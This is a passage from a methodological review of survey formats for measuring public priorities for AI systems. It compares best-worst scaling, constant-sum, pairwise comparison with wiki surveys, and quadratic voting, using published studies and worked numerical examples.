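Best-worst scaling with changed labels gave less stable results than ranking with unchanged labels, so the wording mattered more than the format. In both tasks, people rated benevolence as more important when it was labeled "helpful, honest, forgiving", and security as less important when it was labeled "clean, national security, social order".

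Some of these lists differ in meaning from the names they replaced, since many people who value security have no strong views on cleanliness. Items about AI have the same problem. "Protect privacy" could become "don't reveal personal details, don't keep conversations, don't help people track others", and respondents who agree with the first label might object to part of the second. A more reliable format can't fix this. If anything, it makes the answers to one wording look more solid than they are. A developer could randomly assign respondents different wordings and treat an item's position as uncertain if it depends on the wording.

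### Choosing among features of one treatment

Health researchers have published several warnings about best-worst scaling, but most of them concern a different task. Mühlbacher and colleagues distinguish three types:

- In the object case, people choose among separate items, as in all the examples so far. *Stakeholder preferences for attributes of digital health technologies* used this type, with sets of three, to find out what should count when health services fund digital tools.
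- In the profile case, people see one treatment or state of health and choose its best and worst features, such as "no difficulty with mobility" or "severe difficulty with vision".
- In the multiprofile case, people choose the best and worst of several complete treatments. This is close to a discrete choice experiment.

The profile case is the type of best-worst scaling that health researchers have most often compared with discrete choice experiments. Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, asked 24 staff and students at an Australian university to talk through their decisions about health funding. In one task, they chose which of two treatments to fund, and in the other, they picked the most and least important reasons for funding a single treatment from seven of its features. When each task repeated one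 question, 92% made the same choice between treatments, but only 42% made the same best and worst picks. Three-quarters preferred choosing between treatments.

The best-worst answers were more stable than the 42% figure suggests. Someone guessing at random would repeat a choice between two treatments half the time, but would repeat both picks from seven features only one time in 42. Of the 14 people who failed the best-worst test, ten still repeated one of their two picks.

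The participants' spoken comments are more useful for a developer. Several had trouble with the words "least important". One said of a feature that "it throws me out a bit" because the feature was in fact important. Another worried that calling an irrelevant feature "least important" implied it had some importance. Lists of AI priorities would probably cause the first participant's difficulty often, because people want almost every item on them. Nobody in the interviews showed signs of comparing all the possible pairs, as a literal reading of the choice model would require. Half the participants generally picked the most important feature and then the least important. The model may still fit their answers, but it shouldn't be taken as an account of how they think.

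One remedy is to ask only for the most important item in each set. *UXR Point of View on Product Feature Prioritization* (2025) recommends this version because the usual grid, with one column for "most" and one for "least", is slow and tiring to use with a screen reader. Dropping the "least" question also stops people from insincerely marking down a rival item. But picking only the most important of five items puts four pairs in order, compared with seven when people also pick the least important, so the survey needs more sets or more people.

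In *Is best-worst scaling suitable for health state valuation?*, Krucien, Watson and Ryan also tested the profile case, with 293 glaucoma patients in the United Kingdom. They repeated two questions in each format, and 24% of respondents failed both repeats with best-worst scaling, compared with 13% in the discrete choice experiment, though passing by luck was again harder with best-worst scaling. The patients were also more likely to choose features listed in the middle, both as best and as worst. That could happen with separate items too, so it makes sense to shuffle the items in each set.

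Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves (2017), in *A systematic review comparing the acceptability, validity and concordance*, found 12 health studies that compared discrete choice experiments with best-worst scaling, or one type of best-worst scaling with another. None tested the object case, in which people choose among separate items such as privacy and accuracy. The evidence on stability was mixed. One study found that more than 96% of people were consistent in both formats, while two found discrete choice experiments more consistent than the profile case. Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves concluded that discrete choice experiments and the profile case may be equally valid but measure different things. In one priority-setting survey, the correlation between the two formats' weights was only 0.29. These results are a good reason not to replace a discrete choice experiment with the profile case, but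 they don't show that people are unreliable in the object case.

### Comparisons with constant-sum

Studies comparing best-worst scaling with constant-sum use separate items, and the two formats tend to agree. *A comparison of importance weights and willingness-to-pay measures* (Louviere and Islam, 2008) found that they agreed closely with each other but less well with weights derived from discrete choice experiments. It treated choice experiments as the standard because earlier work had found that they predict behavior outside a survey. The result did not favor Louviere's own method, since he was one of the inventors of best-worst scaling. The findings suggest that asking people directly what is important, in either format, gives a somewhat different answer from inferring it from their choices.

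*An empirical test of six stated importance measures* (Chrzan and Golovashkina, 2006) surveyed 1,284 customers of casual restaurants about ten features, such as the taste of the food and prompt greetings. Each person judged the features' importance using two of six methods, chosen at random. The researchers worked for a market research company and collected the data as part of a commercial study.

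| Measure | Best-worst | Constant-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 171 seconds | 88.5 seconds |
| Separation between items (F-statistic) | 578 | 166 |
| Correlation with overall satisfaction | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Respondents giving every item equal weight | 0% | 7.9% |
| Significant differences between demographic groups, out of 60 tests | 10 | 12 |
| Average weight for taste of food | 34.5% | 23.0% |
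| Average weight for getting the bill on time | 0.8% | 4.7% |

The F-statistic compares the differences between items with the variation among respondents, so a survey with a higher F-statistic needs fewer people to tell the items apart. Best-worst scaling scored much higher. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the statistical method used for its answers fills gaps in one person's data with information from everyone else, which makes respondents look more alike.

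For the satisfaction test, the researchers multiplied each person's weights by their ratings of a restaurant and checked how well the total matched their overall satisfaction. The two formats did about equally well, but best-worst scaling took almost twice as long. For a list of ten items, its main benefits were that nobody could avoid the task by splitting points equally and that the items were easier to tell apart. It didn't reveal more differences between demographic groups, which matters to a developer that wants to know how priorities vary across the public.

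The average weights from the two formats had a correlation of 0.99, but the ratios between weights differed greatly. Taste counted about five times as much as the bill in the constant-sum answers and 43 times as much in the best-worst answers. To check the formats against correct ratios, which preferences don't have, Orme showed 350 people the populations of nine European countries and later used both formats to test what they remembered. The average scores for the three largest, middle three and smallest three countries were in the right order for 72% of people with best-worst scaling and 62% with constant-sum. Overall, best-worst scaling also put all nine countries in the right order, while constant-sum narrowly reversed two pairs.

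In the same data, constant-sum captured the sizes of the differences more accurately, although Orme, whose company sells best-worst software, presents the result as a win for best-worst scaling. Germany has 4.8 times as many people as the Netherlands. The best-worst results exaggerated that ratio to 9.2, while the constant-sum results understated it at 2.6. Across all nine countries, constant-sum shares missed the true shares by an average of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for best-worst scaling. Remembering populations is different from weighing values, but this test gives a developer dividing a budget no reason to prefer best-worst percentages.

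### Use in surveys about AI

OpenAI and Anthropic used other formats in their best-known public input exercises, but outside organizations have applied best-worst scaling to AI. The Australian researchers are one example. Another is Just Capital, which surveys Americans about how companies should behave and used the method with 2,012 US adults in March 2026. In its report, *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*, the top three priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Using AI for advances in health, education and engineering ranked above concerns about jobs and the environment.

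Respondents had to weigh benefits and risks against each other because both were on one list. Anthropic's separate questions about hopes and harms didn't require this. Most of Anthropic's respondents worried about job loss, but the two surveys don't conflict, because a person can worry about losing a job to AI and still put medical progress first.

Just Capital also concluded that public support for AI is conditional on companies managing its risks. The ranking alone can't establish this, because someone who would accept AI without any safeguards could still rank safeguards first, and so could someone who would reject AI even with them. To find out how many people set conditions, the survey would need an anchoring question, such as whether respondents would still support a company's use of AI if it failed to protect their data.

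## Choosing between two options at a time

Pairwise comparison is a best-worst question with only two items, so picking the more important one also settles which is less important. A respondent sees "protect privacy" beside "prevent misuse", picks one and moves on to another pair. Respondents don't have to make points add up or keep five items in mind, and they can stop whenever they like.

The drawback is the number of questions. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for the four items in the running example, 190 for 20 items and 4,950 for 100. Few people would answer 190 questions, so with a long list, different people have to compare different pairs, and the analyst has to combine their answers.

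### From choices to scores

The simplest way to combine them is the average win rate. For each item, the analyst finds the share of people who prefer it to each of the others, then averages those shares. If the 100 people in the example answer all six pairs according to their true weights, the results are:

| Item | Against A | Against M | Against P | Against L | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
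| Accuracy (A) | – | 100% | 70% | 90% | 87% |
| Misuse prevention (M) | 0% | – | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Privacy (P) | 30% | 40% | – | 90% | 53% |
| Minority-language support (L) | 10% | 10% | 10% | – | 10% |

Misuse prevention beats privacy by 60 votes to 40 when people compare the two directly, so a developer who ranks options by head-to-head majorities would put misuse prevention second. Ranking by average win rate puts privacy second, because privacy wins 30 votes against accuracy and misuse prevention wins none. Win rates therefore depend on what else is on the list. If the developer dropped accuracy, misuse prevention would have an average win rate of 75% and privacy 65%, even though nobody had changed their mind about either.

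Doubling each win rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.73 for accuracy, 0 for misuse prevention, 0.07 for privacy and −0.80 for minority-language support. These equal the best-worst scores from the same 100 people, so the choice between the two formats depends on effort and error.

A raw win rate is fair only if every pair comes up equally often. If misuse prevention met accuracy twice as often as it met the other items, it would win only 37.5% of its contests instead of 50%. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the strength of an item's opponents. It gives each item i a value v(i) and assumes that

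P(i beats j) = exp(v(i)) / (exp(v(i)) + exp(v(j)))

Two items of equal value each win half the time. An item whose value is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose value is 2 higher wins 88%. The analyst looks for the values that best explain all the choices, and can then use them to estimate results for pairs that nobody compared. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, X's value is 2 higher than Z's, so X should beat Z 88% of the time.

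The model assumes that everyone's answers come from one set of values, which can mislead when people disagree. Fitted to the example, it puts privacy slightly above misuse prevention and predicts that 53% of people would choose privacy in a direct contest, but only 40% do. The people in the example make no errors, but the model treats their disagreement as random variation around a shared view, and collecting more answers would not help. The reward models that Halpern and colleagues discuss rank answers in the same way, since a Borda score is an average win rate in different units.

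### Wiki surveys

Pairwise comparison makes it easy to add items while a survey is running, because a new item only has to start appearing in pairs. All Our Ideas, a free website for pairwise surveys, relies on this. According to the Citizens Foundation's *Wiki surveys*, it grew out of a Princeton University project led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and launched in 2010.

In *Wiki Surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2015) describe a method they named after Wikipedia. The organizer writes one question and some starting items, called seeds. Respondents vote on as many randomly chosen pairs as they like, and can click "I can't decide" or submit items of their own. If the organizer approves a submission, later respondents see it in their pairs.

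New York City's government used the site in 2010 and 2011 to ask residents how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, of which the city approved 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents, including the winner, a ban on fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. City staff said they would have written about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking. Residents' ideas scored lower on average than the city's, but they made up most of the top ten because there were far more of them and their scores varied more. The voters were volunteers, so the ranking doesn't show what New Yorkers as a whole wanted.

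With 269 ideas there were 36,046 possible pairs, more than the number of responses, and the average voter answered 22 of them. Salganik and Levy therefore first estimate how much each respondent values each idea, including ideas the respondent never saw. Their model is a close relative of Bradley-Terry and assumes that people's values for an idea follow a bell curve. The estimates for someone who voted hundreds of times depend mostly on that person's own votes, but those for someone who voted five times depend mostly on everyone else's, which pulls people with unusual priorities toward the average. Salganik and Levy then calculate each idea's score, which is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent.

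A late submission has a less certain score than a seed because people who left before it arrived could not vote on it.

### The 2023 survey on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a wiki survey the organization ran with OpenAI on All Our Ideas. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans chose between statements about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The sample was matched to the census on age, gender, income and region. The organizers wrote 92 of the statements, and participants contributed another 44 that passed moderation.

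The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. They also removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The survey therefore could not show how many people agreed with that statement.

The 136 statements formed 9,180 pairs, and the Collective Intelligence Project did not report how many votes people cast. If each participant had voted 30 times, each pair would have come up about three times, too few to tell which of its two statements people preferred. But each statement would have appeared about 440 times, enough to estimate its win rate to within about five percentage points.

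The organizers ranked the statements by what they called a Priority Score. They describe it as the ratio of wins to losses, but the numbers look like win rates on the platform's scale of 0 to 100. These are the top and bottom five, with the wording shortened:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
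| AI has controls to check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is dangerous and needs regulating like nuclear weapons | 35 |
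| AI is free to speak as it wishes, as people are | 33 |
| AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five. With a margin of error of about five points, their order could easily have been different.

The organizers concluded that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West. The low score for letting AI run wild supports this. But the call to regulate AI like nuclear weapons finished third from last, so participants seem to have preferred regulation in general to a particularly strict form.

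The organizers also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, and misuse came first among specific risks. The organizers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The votes are weaker evidence for that than they appear. A broad statement, such as a call for enough regulation, covers many risks, which gives it an advantage over a statement about only one. Several winning statements also combine two or more wishes, and hardly anyone would oppose the one about helping people. Someone who voted for these statements might still want most of a safety budget to go toward preventing misuse.

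One low score may be due to a typo. The statement that the model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with was probably meant to say "does not just repeat". Participants who voted against it may have been rejecting flattery from chatbots, which is presumably the concern the statement was meant to measure.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and met six of the participants, who explained that their concerns about relying too much on AI were losing the ability to think critically and trusting unreliable answers. In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. It also pointed to its existing work on AI literacy and said it would support research in line with the recommendations. It did not name any change it would make to a model or to its spending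 because of the survey.

### Asking about the same pair again

Salganik and Levy left it to later research to test whether people give the same answer when they see a pair again. The best evidence comes from a different kind of pairwise question, in which people judge specific cases.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterward and their weight. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognize. The researchers analyzed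 responses from the 52 of the 82 recruits who answered at least half the questions.

On three pairs with an obvious answer, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time, but on three controversial pairs they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. Two answers picked at random from the same person on a controversial pair would differ about one time in five, because either could be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answers throughout. Misclicks don't explain the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

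The researchers tested three possible explanations:

- Haste did not explain the changes. Slower answers were no more stable than quick ones. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of them.
- Having too many features to compare did not explain them either. The patients in one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features, as did those in each controversial pair, yet answers to the obvious pair were 99% stable.
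- Close calls did fit the results. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much each person cared about each feature, and from that how far apart the two patients were in that person's eyes. The closer the patients, the more often the person switched.

The third test was slightly circular because its estimates of closeness drew on answers to the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair would make its two patients look closer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating closeness only from pairs that did not repeat, and they still found the link. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Depending on the pair, participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time.

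In the larger study, conflict between features also seems to have affected consistency more than the number of features that differed. People were most consistent on pairs where the patients differed on all eight features but seven favored the same patient. They were less consistent when only four features differed, with two favoring each patient.

Some people may have changed their answers because they changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and agreement between a person's models was slightly lower for sessions that were further apart. Some participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish. A developer can't tell which from their choices alone and would have to ask people for their reasons.

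This much instability matters less for a group ranking, because people who waver between two close options largely cancel one another out in a big sample. The Bradley-Terry model also uses their wavering to estimate how close the options are. If someone picks one option 86% of the time, the model puts it ahead by about 1.8 on a log-odds scale. The instability matters more when a majority is narrow or when a developer wants to know what one person thinks. On one controversial pair, 52.9% of answers favored the first patient, a lead that means little when 14% of answers went against the person's own usual choice.

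It's unclear how well these figures apply to questions such as whether privacy matters more than accuracy. Such questions have fewer details to weigh, which might make answers more consistent, but they are also vaguer, and people could think of a different situation each time they answer.

### Priorities that a single case can't show

Choices about single cases can be perfectly stable and still leave out important priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, and that choices about one case at a time can hide them.

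In a version of their simplest example, a system has two identical goods to give out, one after the other, and each can go to Ana or Ben. A respondent wants them to have one each. The survey question is who should get the first good. The respondent should pick whoever won't get the second, but isn't told who that is, so the wish for equality gives no reason to pick either.

Now suppose Ana is the respondent's relative and the respondent also cares a little about family. That breaks the tie, so the respondent picks Ana both times. A system that learned from these answers would give Ana both goods. This rule fits every answer perfectly, but it is nearly the worst one available by the respondent's own standards. If equality has 90% of the respondent's weight and family 10%, giving Ana both goods scores 0.10 out of 1, while giving each person one scores 0.95.

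A partial preference can go wrong in the same way. Someone who wants Ana to get 60% of the goods over time and Ben 40% will favor Ana in each separate case, and a system that follows those answers will give Ana everything.

Flanigan and Si prove that when the arguments on each side cancel exactly, as they do for equality in this example, no number of such questions can reveal how much the person cares about the hidden priority. They assume that the respondent gives equal weight to every way the other decisions might go. A respondent who knew that Ben had already received a good could answer easily, so adding such background to a question might recover some of the lost information.

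The same thing could happen with judgments of a model's answers, including the rankings that OpenAI collected. Someone might want a model to criticize political parties evenly across thousands of conversations. They can't express that preference by choosing between a harsher and a gentler draft answer about one party.

Comparisons between general priorities may avoid the problem because the pattern itself can be an item. A respondent can weigh "treat political parties evenly" against "protect privacy" without knowing what the model does in any particular conversation. The problem could return if an item's value depends on what else the developer does. For example, people may care less about spending on one defense against cyberattacks if another already protects against most of the danger, but they can't tell from a simple pair of labels whether it does.

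General comparisons don't show how to apply a priority, so they work better when combined with questions about specific cases. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in their own words and then using those priorities to interpret their choices about cases. They have not yet tried this with real respondents.

### Letting people say they can't decide

Forced choices cause problems with general priorities as well as with single cases. A person may be unable to choose because neither option matters to them or because both matter a great deal. Flanigan and Si illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two targets. The person choosing is indifferent if the targets are an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but conflicted if they are the person's mother and 1,000 strangers.

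Flanigan and Si's model distinguishes conflict from indifference by adding up the reasons for each option separately. Suppose the reasons for the two options add up to 0.50 and 0.45 in one case, and 0.06 and 0.01 in another. The gap is 0.05 both times, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two cases as equally close. Their model can treat the first as conflict and the second as indifference.

People do seem to experience this difficulty. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney choices each, and 18 showed at least one sign of indecision. The signs included hedging, self-correction and outright statements that the choice was hard, so the count includes some mild cases.

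To test how forced choices affect the results, the researchers simulated people with known weights on five priorities. When undecided respondents guessed, chose based on their top priority or favored whichever option was more like themselves, the estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, decisions based on those weights were still nearly optimal, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39% of the value at stake.

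Letting the simulated respondents report indecision made the results much more accurate. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the forced respondents in this comparison behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Choosing privacy over accuracy shows only which one a person prefers, whereas "I can't decide" shows that the person values them almost equally or that neither matters much to them. A single button for both kinds of indecision worked almost as well as two separate buttons.

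The worst approach was to let people skip hard pairs and then ignore the skips, which left an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. All Our Ideas has an "I can't decide" button, but the statistical model that Salganik and Levy describe allows only a win for one item or the other. A developer that uses such a platform should keep the undecided answers. The simplest way to use them is to count an undecided answer as half a win for each item.

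The simulated respondents pressed the button only when they were undecided, but real ones might press it to save effort. The software also chose each question to be as informative as possible, so the benefit could be smaller when pairs are chosen at random, as they were in New York.

*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) argues that pairwise comparison may not be useful when options can have equal weight and choosing one doesn't mean giving up another. Many rules for a model's behavior fit this description better than budget items do. A developer could ask people to rate each of those rules separately and use pairwise comparison only for rules that sometimes conflict.

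## Buying votes at a rising price: quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, the price of a vote rises with the number of votes the respondent has already put on that item. Since n votes cost n² credits, the nth vote alone costs n² − (n − 1)², or 2n − 1. The first vote for privacy costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the tenth 19. Buying votes for one item doesn't raise the price of another, so a respondent with nine votes on privacy would still pay only 1 credit for a first vote on accuracy.

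Surveys often let people buy votes against an item at the same prices as votes for it. Under the usual counting rule, an item's result is the sum of everyone's votes, with votes against it counted as negative (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Organize, Then Vote*). If 50 people each cast five votes for an item and 50 others each cast five against it, the total is zero, the same as for an item nobody cares about. A developer should therefore look at the votes for and against separately.

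### The best sincere ballot

Suppose a respondent thinks one more vote is equally likely to change the outcome on every item. The value of a vote for item i is then proportional to v(i), the respondent's weight for that item. In the running example, the largest group gives accuracy a weight of 40, misuse prevention 35, privacy 20 and minority-language support 5. If every vote cost 1 credit, a member of this group would do best to spend all 100 credits on accuracy, where each vote is worth the most, but the rising price removes that incentive.

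The respondent wants the sum of v(i) × n(i) to be as large as possible without spending more than the budget B. Once an item has n(i) votes, further votes on it cost roughly 2n(i) credits each, so one more credit spent there yields about v(i) / 2n(i). If a credit yielded more on privacy than on accuracy, the respondent could gain by moving credits from accuracy to privacy. On the best ballot no such move helps, so the ratio of v(i) to n(i) is the same for every item, and the votes are proportional to the weights. Spending the whole budget then fixes the number of votes:

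n(i) = √B × v(i) / |v|

Here |v| is the length of the list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the largest group, |v| is √(40² + 35² + 20² + 5²), or about 57, and √B is 10. The best ballot for each group, ignoring the need for whole votes, is:

| Group | Accuracy | Misuse prevention | Privacy | Minority-language support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
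| 30 people | 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 people | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Share of all votes | 35% | 28% | 27% | 10% |

A developer who reported credits instead of votes would exaggerate the gaps between priorities, because only the votes keep the ratios between the weights. A member of the largest group, for example, spends 49 credits on accuracy and less than 1 on minority-language support. The square is the only power that preserves the ratios. If n votes cost n³ credits, someone who cared four times as much about one item as another would buy only twice as many votes for it.

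The vote shares are close to the averages from honest constant-sum answers, which were 34.5, 27.5, 26.5 and 11.5. Minority-language support gets a slightly smaller share because people who concentrate on one item get fewer votes from the same budget. The ten people who care mostly about it get about 14 votes each, while everyone else gets more than 17.

If everyone answers sincerely and carefully, quadratic voting adds little to a constant-sum question. The argument for it is that it gives people less reason to exaggerate. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that people with a budget and a constant price per vote concentrate their votes on one or two key issues. Respondents in Amster and colleagues' polls instead split their points fairly evenly, but they had little to gain by exaggerating and might have concentrated their points if a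 real decision had depended on the total.

The formula describes an ideal respondent, and real ballots can depart from it in several ways. The first is rounding, since surveys generally allow only whole votes. For someone with weights of 40, 35, 20 and 5, three ballots tie for best: 7, 6, 3 and 2 votes; 8, 5, 3 and 1; and 7, 5, 5 and 1. The last gives misuse prevention and privacy the same number of votes, although the person cares much more about misuse prevention. Because the ballots tie, the person's votes could also change from one survey to the next while their priorities stay the same.

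People may also misunderstand the prices. Someone used to dividing points might spend 40 credits on accuracy, 35 on misuse prevention, 20 on privacy and 5 on minority-language support. That buys 6.3, 5.9, 4.5 and 2.2 votes, which makes the four items look closer in importance than that person thinks they are. If everyone in the example treated credits like points, minority-language support would get 15% of the votes instead of 10%.

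Finally, votes for different items may not be equally likely to affect the result. If members of the largest group expect accuracy to win easily, they might think a vote for it is half as likely to make a difference as a vote for another item. They should then halve accuracy's weight, giving them 4.4 votes for accuracy and 7.7 for misuse prevention. The formula also assumes that people vote once and don't coordinate. Two accounts can buy more votes for an item than one account with the same total credits.

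### Credits and money

In the original version of quadratic voting, which Quarfoot and colleagues trace to a 2012 paper by the economist Glen Weyl, people buy votes with real money. For example, if a city proposes new bicycle lanes, residents can buy one vote for or against them for $1, two for $4 or three for $9. The side with more votes wins, and the city either returns the money to residents or uses it to fund the project. In theory, the method becomes more likely to produce the decision with the greatest total benefit as the number of voters grows.

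When votes are bought with money, a resident who doesn't care about bicycle lanes will keep the money for other things, so the amount people spend shows how much they care compared with their neighbors. Fixed credits are worthless outside the ballot, so respondents have no reason to save them. Someone who cares passionately about all four items in the example will cast the same ballot as someone who barely cares about any of them, if their weights are in the same proportions. Credits can therefore show that a person cares twice as much about accuracy as about privacy, but not that one person cares more about privacy than another does.

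In return, credits give rich and poor people the same voting budget. If ten votes cost a total of $100, some people would barely notice the expense and others couldn't afford it. Quarfoot and colleagues used credits partly to avoid this problem, and a developer consulting the public would probably do the same. But the developer shouldn't then claim that the result maximizes total benefit, because the theory behind that claim assumes that people give up something of value outside the vote.

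### Comparisons with rating scales

Researchers have mainly tested quadratic voting against rating scales, on which people say how strongly they favor or oppose each proposal. Rating scales are easy to outperform at revealing trade-offs, because they let people give every item the top rating.

Quarfoot and colleagues surveyed members of a US online panel about ten policies, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point rating scale, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or the scale followed by the quadratic survey. About 1,000 people completed each version. Completion rates were similar, at 68% for the rating scale and 65% for the other two versions.

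| Measure | Rating scale only | Quadratic survey only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of changes to earlier answers | 1 | 5 |
| Share of policies on which people changed their answer | 8% | 35% |
| Respondents' rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Quarfoot and colleagues interpret the extra changes as a sign of careful thought. Some probably do reflect it, but the budget also forces changes. On a ballot of 7, 6, 3 and 2 votes, moving one vote from the last item to the second raises the cost from 98 credits to 108, so the respondent has to cut votes elsewhere.

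The researchers also asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. Among strong supporters of a policy, 42.3% of those who used the rating scale asked for information about it, as did 42.8% of those who used the quadratic survey and cast at least three votes for it. The quadratic survey had the advantage of distinguishing among these supporters, since those who cast four or more votes were more likely to ask for information than those who cast three. The rating scale put all its strongest supporters in one category. But ticking a box for more information takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence about what people would do.

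Fewer respondents than expected cast zero votes on a policy. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some used leftover credits to buy single votes on issues they had no opinion about. If the same happened in a survey about AI, a minor item could collect many votes from people who only wanted to use up their credits. The researchers suggest selling fractions of a vote or letting people save unused credits.

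### Predicting what people do

Donations are a harder test because they cost the donor money. *In a nutshell* (2022), from the Crowd Dynamics Lab at the University of Illinois, summarizes experiments the lab published in 2021. Online workers gave their opinions on either social causes or aspects of watching a video, using a rating scale or a quadratic survey assigned at random. They also had a chance to win $35, and said how much of it they would donate to each cause or to improving each aspect of the video. Answers to the quadratic survey matched these donations significantly better than rating-scale answers did. Medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones, according to the summary, which gives no effect sizes.

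A third experiment tested which part of the format was responsible. Answers were not significantly better than those from a rating scale when there was a fixed budget but a constant price per vote, which is close to a constant-sum question, or when prices rose but there was no budget. The lab concluded that the budget and the rising price are both necessary, but described these results as preliminary. Showing that a constant price does worse than a rising one would require comparing the two directly, rather than comparing each with a rating scale.

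Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *Who cares?*, tested several kinds of costly action. They surveyed 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the US population about ten policy issues. Each person used one of three formats, chosen at random:

- a seven-point rating scale
- the same scale plus a question about how important the issue was to them personally
- a quadratic survey with 100 credits

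Respondents then decided whether to donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group on either side of the debate about guns or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 people took a second survey, in which they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They also decided how much money to give a stranger, and could change the amount after learning that the stranger had supported immigration and opposed gun control.

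For each format, the researchers estimated how much people's behavior differed between the lowest and highest possible answers. The table shows how much larger this difference was with the quadratic survey than with the basic rating scale, in standard deviations of the behavior.

| Action | Quadratic survey's advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to a group on gun control | 0.59 | 0.14 |
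| Donating to a group on immigration | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Writing about the minimum wage | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Writing about abortion | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Cutting the stranger's gift, in dollars | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Cutting the stranger's gift, as a share of the gift | 0.98 | 0.37 |

For gun control, the advantage was equivalent to about $20 in donations. The quadratic survey also did clearly better on immigration, abortion and one of the two measures of the stranger's gift, but not on the minimum wage. Adding the importance question to the rating scale reduced the quadratic survey's advantage. The only clear advantage left was for gun control donations, at 0.38 standard deviations.

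These figures probably make the quadratic survey look better at predicting behavior than it is. Many people choose the end of a rating scale, but few reach the end of a quadratic one, because seven votes on an issue take almost half the budget. Comparing the two ends therefore means comparing more extreme people in the quadratic survey. Suppose answers in both formats correlated 0.3 with donations, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.35 and the votes only 0.20. The estimated differences in donations between the ends would be 0.86 standard deviations for ratings and 1.5 for votes. The quadratic survey would appear to have an advantage of 0.64, even though it predicted donations no better. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the answers increased along with the useful information.

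The format is still useful for finding the people who care most about something almost everyone supports. On the rating scale, most people strongly favored requiring employers to pay women and men equally. In the quadratic survey, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they gave the policy. Most people would probably say that an AI model should protect privacy, and the number of votes they cast for it could help a developer identify who cares about it most.

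In an appendix, Cavaillé and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require respondents to think about their chances of changing an outcome. They assume that people dislike misstating their opinions, and mind it more on some issues than on others. When the budget is too small for the answers they would give on a rating scale, respondents tone down all their answers, but least on the issues where a misstatement bothers them most. Someone who claims to feel strongly about gun control out of party loyalty might therefore give up votes on that issue first. The explanation works only if people care more about reporting their sincere opinions than those they have borrowed from a party. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

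The theory also suggests that the size of the budget matters. People with plenty of credits can answer as freely as on a rating scale. People with too few may cut votes at random to stay within the budget, which could explain why small budgets did worse in the Illinois experiments.

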